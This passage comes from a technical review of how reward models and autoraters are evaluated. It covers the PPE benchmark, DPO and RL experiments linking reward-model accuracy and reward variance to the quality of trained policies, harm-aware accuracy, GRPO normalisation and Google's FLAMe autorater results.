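Frick and colleagues reduce each curve to three numbers: its peak, its value at K = 32, and its average squared distance from the ceiling. They chose 32 partly because picking the best of 32 responses shifts a policy's outputs about as far, in KL divergence, as PPO training does. Many of the reward models' curves fell on the coding test. How far a curve falls also depends on which model's responses the reward model chooses among. In a re-analysis of PPE's data, *Whether or Where?* (2026) reports that Eurus-RM-7B's coding curve fell 1.1 points from its peak on Llama 3 8B's responses and 17.8 points on Claude 3 Haiku's. Developers checking whether a reward model is safe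 for best-of-32 should therefore draw the curve with their own policy.

### Training one policy nine ways

Frick and colleagues trained their policies with DPO. Its loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models, but a response's score is now how much more likely the policy has become to write it than the starting model was:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

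Here $\sigma(z)$ means $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. Before training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and 500 each from MMLU-Pro and MATH. Nine reward models each scored all of these answers to label the training pairs. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring answer became the chosen response, and the answer at a randomly drawn place in its ranking became the rejected response. The draw was the same for all nine reward models, so the nine training sets differed only in how the reward models ranked the answers.

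For six days in September 2024, Arena users compared the nine trained policies and three untrained Llama models without seeing the models' names. They cast 12,190 votes, with about 2,000 involving each model. Frick and colleagues turned the votes into Arena scores, which work like chess ratings.

| Reward model | Arena score of its policy | Accuracy on human votes | Spearman over 20 models | Accuracy on checkable answers |
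|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 0.91 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 62.1% | 0.76 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 0.69 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 0.89 | 61% |
| *None (untrained policy)* | 1178 | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 0.88 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% |
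| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 61.0% | 0.76 | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% |

The best result is a gain of 38 points over the untrained policy, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against it. The untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama scored only 50 points above the 8-billion one, so training on the right labels closed most of the gap between the two sizes.

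Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored below the untrained one. The lowest-scoring policy was trained with Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest reward model in the group. The policy's 95% interval (1163 to 1180) overlaps with the untrained policy's (1168 to 1187), so training may not have made the policy worse, but there is no sign that it helped. Adjusting the scores for length and formatting barely changes the policies' ranking.

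### What predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena scores of the models trained with each reward model. Accuracy on human votes was the best single metric, while Spearman correlation over the 20 models barely predicted the scores. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the best Spearman correlation in the table, but the policy trained with it was nearly the worst.

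The Preference Proxy Evaluations paper suggests that accuracy works better because it tests the reward model one pair at a time. This makes sense for DPO, where both responses in every training pair came from the same Llama model, so knowing that GPT-4o usually beats a weaker model doesn't help label the pair. LMArena's own summary, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, proposes using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and Spearman correlation to choose a judge for ranking models.

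Accuracy and AUC on the checkable answers also predicted the votes, though less well. Maths was the most informative of the five tests. The peaks and end points of the best-of-K curves were less informative, but Frick and colleagues think they may matter more for training methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation.

A later analysis of the same data also supports using pairwise accuracy to evaluate reward models that choose among responses. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) ranked PPE's 14 reward models by how much correctness they lose when they pick the best of 32 responses, then compared that ranking with the rankings given by various statistics. The comparison used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs are in the same order. Tau was 0.86 for pairwise accuracy and 0.64 for an ordinary correlation between scores and correctness over all prompts.

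The result for human votes depends heavily on two reward models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which are the most accurate of the nine and trained the two best policies. The overall accuracies and Arena scores in the table correlate at about 0.71, but at only about 0.28 without these two. Among the other seven, accuracy only weakly predicts the Arena score. OffsetBias, for example, ranks eighth of nine on accuracy but trained the fourth-best policy. It has the second-highest accuracy on checkable answers, and its developers had tried to remove common biases from its training data, so it may have strengths that agreement with Arena voters doesn't measure.

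PPE also had an advantage in predicting the final votes, because those votes, the preference data and most of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena. A reward model that accurately predicts what Arena users like should do well on the benchmark and also label the training pairs in a way that leads to responses the same kind of user likes. The accuracy figure may be less predictive for a company whose users want something else.

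RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. For example, Liu and colleagues list the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model at 90.2 on RewardBench and the 7-billion one at 87.6, but the policy trained with the smaller one had an Arena score 31 points higher. Frick and colleagues had picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, so the result doesn't imply that a low score is a good sign, and it can't show whether the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones. It does suggest that differences near the top of the leaderboard meant little by September 2024. Contamination may have contributed, since both Skywork models come from the company whose preference data overlapped with RewardBench's prompts, and neither improved the policy.

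### The weakest category

Frick and colleagues also tried different ways of combining each reward model's scores across six categories of Arena comparison: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, maths, and pairs of similar responses. They rescaled each category to have the same mean and spread, so that a low score meant doing badly compared with other reward models. They then summarised each reward model by its lowest category score, its highest, or a point in between. For nearly every metric, summaries closer to the lowest score predicted the votes better. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80 near the low end.

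The paper's explanation is that a reward model has to work well on every kind of input, because the policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak, such as maths for autorater A in the earlier example.

This is plausible for PPO, but it fits the experiment less well. In the DPO runs, the starting model had written every response before training began, so the reward model never scored new responses from the policy as it trained. A weak domain could still do damage by adding misleading pairs to the training data. But the damage should then depend on how many of the pairs come from that domain, which a suitably weighted average would also capture.

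The evidence for using the weakest category is also thin. Rescaling the published category accuracies over the nine reward models gives a correlation of about 0.71 for the average and 0.76 for the minimum, though the exact figures depend on which models the rescaling includes. Switching from the average to the minimum changes the order of the nine in only one place. Nemotron is close to average on maths and instruction following but poor at coding, so it drops below OffsetBias, which is somewhat weak at everything. That swap matches the votes, in which OffsetBias's policy scored 28 points higher. Finding the same pattern in other metrics adds little evidence, since they all use the same nine policies and votes.

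A reward model's worst category is still worth checking before the model is used for training, because the check takes little effort and over-optimisation is a more serious danger in online training than it was in PPE's experiment. But PPE gives little reason to choose a reward model with a better score in its worst category over one with a clearly better average.

### Tests since 2024

Frick and colleagues warn that their results apply to one base model and one training method, and that PPO might need different qualities in a reward model. Later studies have tried other methods, mostly with automatic tests instead of voters.

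The most direct follow-up is *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used several generative reward models to train Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, so the reward models had to score new outputs throughout. Their accuracy on PPE's human preference data had a correlation of only 0.22 with the trained policies' average results on eight tests. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored 65.2 and 65.1 on PPE, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B became much worse. The correlation is low partly because the reward models' accuracies all lay between 62% and 66%. But developers choosing among decent reward models face differences this small, and in this setting PPE's best metric gave almost no guidance.

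Online DPO, in which the policy generates new pairs throughout training, is closer to the original experiment. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares creative-writing judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Those ratings came from a larger judge model, so human readers might disagree with them.

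Other work confirms that RewardBench is a poor guide to training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to better results on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. The policy earned higher scores from the 7-billion-parameter reward model by writing longer answers, while response lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. The Fudan NLP Lab, which built the RMB benchmark, also trained policies with several reward models and found that RewardBench scores correlated poorly with the results. RMB scores correlated positively, and its best-of-N items generally correlated more strongly than its pairs.

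A benchmark can predict training results better when its content matches the goal. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models using GRPO, a relative of PPO. Scores on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10%. This fits the idea that PPE benefited from taking its test data and voters from the same site.

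Predicting over-optimisation and predicting final quality are separate goals. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025) reports that benchmark designs that correlated extremely highly with the degree of over-optimisation correlated less strongly with some kinds of downstream performance. A developer who picks the reward model with the flattest best-of-K curve may therefore give up some quality.

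The closest later test with real users measured how well a reward model evaluates chatbots instead of how well it trains them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a reward model learned to predict whether users would react to a chatbot's answer with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests. The reward model therefore ranked the ten versions well, but this doesn't show which of several reward models would train the best chatbot.

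Researchers still use PPE as a standard test, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). Scores on the checkable answers have risen more than scores on the human votes. An 8-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues scores 75.1% on the checkable answers and 70.6% on the human votes, while Athene-RM-70B scored 69% and 66.6% in 2024. A more capable judge does not necessarily agree more with Arena users. Lai and colleagues measured 69.8% agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.7% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

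## Why equally accurate reward models train different policies

Ranking accuracy predicted human votes fairly well in Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment, but it had almost no predictive value in Lai and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs. Accuracy measures only how many pairs a reward model ranks wrongly. What a policy learns can also depend on which pairs those are, how far apart the scores are, and whether the policy would ever write the compared answers during training.

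### Ten reward models with known faults

Public reward models differ in base model, data and settings, so it is hard to tell why one trains a better policy than another. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, varied only one factor. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same 105,000 or so preference pairs, but first swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a different share of the pairs for each model.

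Nobody knows the true quality of millions of answers, so each of the ten took a turn as the "gold" reward model, whose scores count as true quality by definition. The other nine served as imperfect substitutes. A substitute's accuracy is how often it agrees with the gold model about RewardBench's pairs. To measure its usefulness, Wen and colleagues optimised a policy with it and compared the gain with what the gold model itself would have achieved:

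$$\text{share of the gain} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{substitute}}) - J(\pi_{\text{start}})}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_{\text{start}})}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold score. If the starting policy averages 1 and training raises that to 3 with the gold model and 2.5 with the substitute, the substitute delivers 75% of the gain from the gold model.

Wen and colleagues tested substitute reward models with best-of-N sampling, using 1,280 answers per prompt, and with PPO. Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the best-of-N results and 0.61 with the PPO results. They call this weak, which seems harsh for correlations of this size, but substitutes with nearly the same accuracy often gave quite different results. With PPO, picking the most accurate substitute was about as good as always getting the second-best of the nine policies.

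The set-up also makes prediction easier than it would be in practice, because flipping labels produces reward models of very different quality. A developer choosing among good reward models is usually comparing similar ones. In a variation on the experiment, ten reward models were trained on increasingly large portions of the same data. Accuracy was a much worse predictor of best-of-N results for these ten than for reward models of different sizes, possibly because the ten were so similar.

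### Which test data predicted better

Wen and colleagues then changed the test data to see what would improve the prediction.

**Prompts.** As GPT-4o rewrote a larger share of the test prompts, reward model accuracy on them became a steadily worse predictor of PPO results, even when the rewriting kept the meaning. Best-of-N results were less sensitive to paraphrase, but accuracy predicted them better when the test prompts matched in subject. Accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results on maths, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other categories. Under PPO this advantage disappeared, and maths accuracy correlated at only 0.15 with maths results. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's answers to others.

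Taking a test's responses from the policy that the reward model will train slightly raised the test's correlation with PPO results, from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered its correlation with best-of-N results from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the responses mattered more. Best-of-N results were easiest to predict from pairs of a middling and a poor response, and PPO results from pairs of a very good and a middling one. This is likely because PPO pushes the policy further, so the policy ends up writing answers near the top of the scale, which the reward model needs to judge correctly.

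**Responses per prompt.** Scoring five responses to each prompt instead of two, and counting every pair among them, raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO and from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N. For a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt were generally better than more prompts. But when the budget limited the number of annotator comparisons, the extra responses brought no clear benefit for PPO.

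Most of these improvements are small compared with the noise. The same PPO setting, with no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, has a correlation of 0.61 in the main results and 0.48 in an appendix. In that appendix, adding a moderate penalty raised the correlation to 0.67, so this training setting affected the correlation more than most changes to the test did.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy ought to predict if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent random error, with both following bell curves of variance $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. Then each point of reward that the policy gains brings, on average,

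$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

points of true quality. If the errors vary as much as quality does, accuracy is 75% and half of any gain is real. Under this assumption accuracy would fix the outcome completely, and true quality would never fall. In the experiment, some substitutes strayed far from the predicted curve. With one gold model, the true score kept rising or levelled off as best-of-N selection became stronger. With another, it fell for nearly all the substitutes, including some of similar accuracy. Their errors must have had some pattern that selection could exploit.

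### Scores that lie too close together

Suppose one reward model gives three answers 0, 0.5 and 1, and another gives them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank the answers identically, so their accuracy is the same. But policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, also use the size of the gaps. In the simplest case, where every answer has its own adjustable weight, the weight of answer $y$ changes at the rate

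$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$, and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward on this prompt. If the three answers are equally likely, the push towards the best one is 0.17 with the first reward model and 0.003 with the second.

Razin and colleagues measure this spread with the reward variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean over the answers that the policy writes:

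$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The reward variance is 0.17 for the first reward model and 0.00007 for the second. The time needed to raise the reward by a given amount provably grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of $-1/3$. The variances differ by a factor of 2,500, so the minimum time is about 14 times longer for the second model. True quality can't improve quickly either if the policy is barely changing.

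Multiplying the second model's scores by 50 would remove the difference in this example, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same overall scale before comparing them. Even then, a model's scores for answers to the same prompt can have low variance. A reward model might score every answer to an easy prompt around 2 and every answer to a hard one around -2, so that most of the variation in its scores is between prompts.

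The policy in the main experiment was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, trained on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data. The reward model ArmoRM served as the ground truth. Five reward models had accuracies of 59% to 66% on the policy's own answers and reward variances of 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth used ArmoRM's own scores but divided them by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This didn't change how it ranked the answers to each prompt, so its accuracy was perfect, but its variance was only 0.11. It improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did.

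The sixth model is an extreme case because it was effectively switched off for half the prompts. More surprisingly, during roughly the first pass through the prompts, training with one of the imperfect reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training with unaltered ArmoRM. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

Across the six reward models, variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after half a pass through the prompts. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of -0.28, and an average of variance and accuracy reached 0.94. When the experiment was repeated with a smaller policy, different initial training or another reward model as the ground truth, the correlations were lower, at 0.26 to 0.41 for variance alone and 0.29 to 0.89 for the average. Variance is therefore useful alongside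 accuracy but can't replace it. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. The policies quickly learned to score highly on it, but their true quality rarely rose as much as it did with the other three, because RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate.

Variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write, so the best reward model can change with the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B scores 74.5 on RewardBench and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scores 90.9. Razin and colleagues used these two and two other reward models to train two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. With the version they had first tuned on example answers, the Tulu model gave the largest gain (0.32, against 0.28 for GRM-Llama). With Meta's instruction-tuned version, the Tulu model gave the smallest gain (0.10) and GRM-Llama the largest (0.12).

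None of this applies to best-of-N sampling, which uses only the ranking of responses. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N, however close together its scores are.

### Rescaling rewards within a group

Some training methods seem to solve the variance problem automatically. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the policy write several answers to a prompt and turns their scores into advantages, the numbers that determine how strongly each answer becomes more or less likely:

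$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

GRPO subtracts the mean reward for a prompt's group of responses from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 therefore become -1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adaptive step size, with larger steps on prompts where the rewards vary little.

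This works if the small gaps are real. Suppose instead that every score contains a random error of about 0.01. With scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 the error makes no practical difference, but with 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 it will often put the wrong answer on top. GRPO gives both groups the same influence, so the policy learns from these mistakes at full strength. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a general version of this. With $K$ answers per prompt, the error in GRPO's estimate of the right update has a lower limit proportional to

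$$\frac{1}{K \cdot \text{reward variance}}$$

so, other things being equal, halving the variance doubles the unavoidable error. Sampling more answers reduces it, at a cost.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested GRPO with and without the division. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, leaving it out improved both the quality and the variety of the policy's answers. On maths problems with a reliable right-or-wrong reward, it made little difference. Scores from learned reward models are noisy and closely spaced, so GRPO's rescaling is least reliable when low variance is a concern. Multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same drawback, and Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it did not change their results.

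They also repeated the comparison of public reward models with GRPO, and the best one still varied with the policy. These runs used two answers per prompt, so dividing by the standard deviation always gave the same pair of advantages, one positive and one negative, however far apart the scores were. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting, the policy learned only which answer scored higher. Yet for Pythia-1B, two reward models that were both 70.0% accurate on the policy's own answers produced gains of 0.131 and 0.067. Differences in the size of the score gaps can't explain this, so it probably matters which pairs each reward model got wrong.

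### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) sorts reward errors by how they affect a policy during training. The group shares members with Razin's and builds on the same theory.

| Error | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful | The policy learns to write the bad answer |
| A bad answer that the policy often writes gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can get stuck on it |
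| An answer gets a wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Benign | The answer doesn't become more likely |
| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign | It hardly affects the updates |
| A mediocre answer that the policy writes more often than the best one gets a low score | Beneficial | The policy has one less place to get stuck |

The last row is the surprising one. Shang and colleagues illustrate it with a policy that can give five answers. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have -1 each. At the start, the policy gives the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and the bad ones 15% each, so its average true reward is 0.

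By the formula above, the push towards an answer is its probability times its lead over the average reward. The push is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best answer and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre answer's weight grows eight times as fast. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer at first becomes less likely, even though every score is correct. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, its average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer's lead is then only about 0.2, and the policy almost never writes it, so the push towards it is very small.

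If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer -1, the average reward falls to -0.9, the push towards the best answer becomes 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the push on the mediocre answer turns slightly negative. The policy then moves directly to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this error has no upper limit, because the delay with correct scores is longer the rarer the best answer is at the start.

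The proof treats the answers as unrelated, which is unrealistic for a language model because learning to write a decent essay usually makes a very good one more likely too. Shang and colleagues show that when the mediocre and best answers are similar enough, the policy need not stall, and a low score for the mediocre answer can then keep the policy from ever reaching the best one. Whether an error helps therefore depends on how the policy generalises, which we can't determine from the scores alone.

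Stalling happens in real language models, and GRPO does not prevent it. Shang and colleagues added two formatting conditions to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. In one version, a response earned half a point for each condition it met. If one condition was much easier than the other, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one. In another version, a response earned a reward only if it met both conditions. This could teach the policy both, but in about half of the runs it learned neither because it too rarely met both by chance.

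### Harm-aware accuracy

To make use of these categories, Shang and colleagues changed the definition of ranking accuracy. A test item has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and one or more worse responses $y^-_k$. Ordinary accuracy counts the item as correct if every worse response scores below the preferred one. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if every worse response scores below the policy's average:

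$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in S} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_k r(x,y^-_k) < \max\{\,r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\,\}\right]$$

$S$ is the set of test items, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of ten answers the policy writes to prompt $x$ before training.

If a reward model scores the preferred response 0.2 and the worse one 0.3, the ranking is an error under ordinary accuracy. It is not an error under harm-aware accuracy if the policy's own answers score 0.5 on average, because training will make the policy less likely to write either response. For a weaker policy whose answers average 0.1, the ranking is an error under both measures, because training would favour the worse response. The same reward model can therefore have a different harm-aware accuracy for every policy.

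Harm-aware accuracy can be too lenient. If the preferred response in the example is excellent, a score of 0.2 steers the policy away from something it should learn, and the measure doesn't capture this loss. Preference data can't identify such cases, because it shows only which response is better, not whether the better one is good.

### Thirteen reward models and four policies

Shang and colleagues tested the measure by training four small policies with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 30.6 to 84.1. They trained the policies with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. They again used ArmoRM's scores as the ground truth, both to grade the policies and to decide which response in each test pair was better.

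They report that harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but that the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Their published results give roughly these Spearman correlations:

| Policy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on the training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on the training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | -0.24 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
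| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | -0.40 | -0.11 | just under 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | -0.89 | -0.21 | -0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The improvement comes almost entirely from the two Llama policies. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two measures rank the reward models identically. This policy has had no instruction training, and its answers score so low that the worse response in a test pair almost never scores below their average. With only 13 reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and neither measure's correlation on the training prompts is close to that.

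A developer mostly cares about which reward model ranks first. Ordinary accuracy ranks OffsetBias first for all four policies. Choosing it loses 26% of the best available gain for the larger Llama, 18% for the smaller one, 16% for OLMo and 3% for Qwen. Harm-aware accuracy ranks GRM-Llama3.2-3B first for both Llamas and OLMo. It is the best choice for both Llamas, but it loses 22% of the best available gain for OLMo. The apparent success of harm-aware accuracy therefore comes largely from moving one reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, from second place to first.

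Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was the worst predictor for every policy. Its prompts and responses must be too unlike those in training, because Shang and colleagues had relabelled the items with ArmoRM's preferences, which rules out a different idea of quality as the reason. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that rewriting the test prompts weakens the prediction for PPO. All 13 reward models improved OLMo by similar amounts, between 0.21 and 0.28, so the near-perfect reversal for that policy reflects only small differences.

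Similar patterns appeared with other training prompts, with another reward model as the ground truth, and when a GPT model judged the trained policies instead. Shang and colleagues also mention similar results with GRPO. A variant that gave more weight to responses the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

Two of the reward models show how little accuracy can settle. On the training prompts, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward is 82.8% accurate and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B is 82.6% accurate. The changes in true reward after training were:

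| Policy | Trained with InternLM2 | Trained with Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | -1.95 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | -0.97 | 2.20 |

InternLM2 was the best of all 13 reward models for OLMo, but it made two other policies much worse. Those two presumably produced answers that InternLM2 scores too highly, while OLMo did not, at least in two passes through the prompts. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't predict this problem for the smaller Llama, where the two reward models score 85.0% and 85.2%. The public RewardBench 2 leaderboard does show a large gap, with 39.0 for InternLM2 and 68.2 for Skywork. But a low score there doesn't reliably predict a bad policy, since RM-Gemma-2B scores only 30.6 and trained the second-best policy for both OLMo and the larger Llama.

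### A property of the combination

How useful a reward model is for training depends on the policy and the algorithm, and these results give no support to the idea that a better benchmark could measure its usefulness as a fixed property. Reward variance and the risk of stalling both depend on what the policy is likely to write, and the algorithm determines whether the gaps between scores matter. The lineage effect in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs is consistent with this.

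The size of these effects in practice is much less certain. All three experiments treat a reward model's scores as the truth, and ArmoRM, the reward model Razin and Shang mainly use, agreed with only about 61% of the human votes in PPE. A policy that improves on ArmoRM's scores may therefore not improve in people's judgment. The DPO experiment behind PPE did use human votes, but it had only one starting policy, so it can't show whether the reward model that produces the best results for people depends on the starting policy. The policies were also small, with 1 to 3 billion parameters in Razin's and Shang's experiments and 8 billion in Wen's. Larger policies may write the best answer more often at the start of training, which would make stalling rarer. They may also be better at finding a reward model's errors.

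A developer can test a reward model most directly with a short training run that uses the actual policy and algorithm and is graded by something other than that reward model. Repeating this for dozens of candidates takes a lot of compute, so accuracy is still useful for narrowing the field, preferably measured on the prompts the policy will train on. Measuring reward variance as well adds little work, since it takes only a few sampled answers per prompt, and the same samples can be used for every candidate. A short run can still mislead, however. In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, the imperfect reward model's early lead over ArmoRM lasted only about one pass through the prompts.

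## FLAMe: one autorater tested on twelve benchmarks and 53 tasks

A team that wants one autorater for summaries, code and translations can't run a training experiment for every use, but it can test the autorater on many held-out tasks, meaning tasks not used to train it. A good example is FLAMe, which Vu and colleagues at Google trained on 102 rating tasks and tested on 53 tasks, grouped into 12 benchmarks. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, at least one version of FLAMe beat GPT-4 and Claude 3. A little extra training raised FLAMe's RewardBench score, but its average on the other 11 benchmarks fell slightly.

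### One format for 102 rating tasks

Many earlier fine-tuned judges were trained on only one or two tasks. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) argues that training on a single task with a fixed prompt turns a language model into a classifier for that task that no longer generalises to others. Vu and colleagues instead sought variety, gathering 5.3 million human judgements from earlier research on general quality, factual accuracy, maths, code and safety. They left out datasets labelled by models such as GPT-4.

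The FLAMe paper defines tasks narrowly. In HelpSteer, for example, people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and each quality can be a separate task. Two datasets with the same question also count as two tasks, so the 102 tasks cover fewer than 102 different kinds of judgment.

Every example has the same three-part text format. The instructions define the task, the context contains the material to judge, and the evaluation contains the human verdict. FLAMe learns to write the evaluation from the other two parts. In the earlier example about the Henry Moore sculpture, the context is the article and its summary, and the evaluation is "No" with a short explanation. Because the instructions define the task, a user can ask for a kind of judgement that the training data lacked, such as which of two poems is better.

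FLAMe started as PaLM-2-24B, a Google language model that could already follow instructions. Training took 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, for a total of about 960,000 examples, less than a fifth of the collection.

### The results

Eleven of the twelve benchmarks are held out. HelpSteer is "held in" because its test items, though new, come from a dataset that FLAMe trained on. Vu and colleagues used RewardBench's four main categories in full and at most 256 random examples from every other task.

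| Benchmark | What the autorater judges | FLAMe | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Lead of best FLAMe version over best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContrSearch | Continuations of a text | 69.9 | 55.8 | 45.1 | +12.4 |
| HelpSteer (held in) | Five qualities of an answer | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.3 | +7.1 |
| RankGen | Continuations of a text | 62.1 | 62.5 | 55.1 | +3.5 |
| AlpacaFarm | Answers to instructions | 58.2 | 49.6 | 49.6 | +2.7 |
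| SummFeedback | Quality of a summary | 48.0 | 46.5 | 31.6 | +2.3 |
| RewardBench | Chat, safety, maths and code answers | 86.0 | 85.9 | 80.7 | +1.9 |
| CoPoet | Poems | 53.6 | 56.9 | 49.0 | +0.6 |
| LLM-AggreFact | Whether a document supports a claim | 81.1 | 80.6 | 79.2 | +0.5 |
| Dipper | Paraphrases | 48.3 | 45.0 | 50.6 | -2.3 |
| LFQAEval | Long answers to questions | 74.2 | 77.0 | 71.1 | -2.8 |
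| HHH | Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | 91.4 | 94.6 | 94.6 | -3.2 |
| LitTrans | Literary translations | 67.2 | 67.6 | 71.1 | -3.2 |

The last column compares the best of three FLAMe versions with the best of six other models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8×7B. No single FLAMe version won eight benchmarks. Plain FLAMe beat all four OpenAI and Anthropic models on six. It beat GPT-4 on seven and lost on five, and it beat Claude 3 Opus on nine and lost on three.

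Some of these wins are weak evidence that FLAMe is the better judge. With 256 items, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The CoPoet scores are consistent with a test of 153 items, and if that was its size, the winning version of FLAMe beat GPT-4 by one item. The comparison may also favour FLAMe because every model received FLAMe's instructions, in a format that only FLAMe had trained on. Yue and colleagues' results on RewardBench 2 show how much a prompted judge can gain from better instructions.

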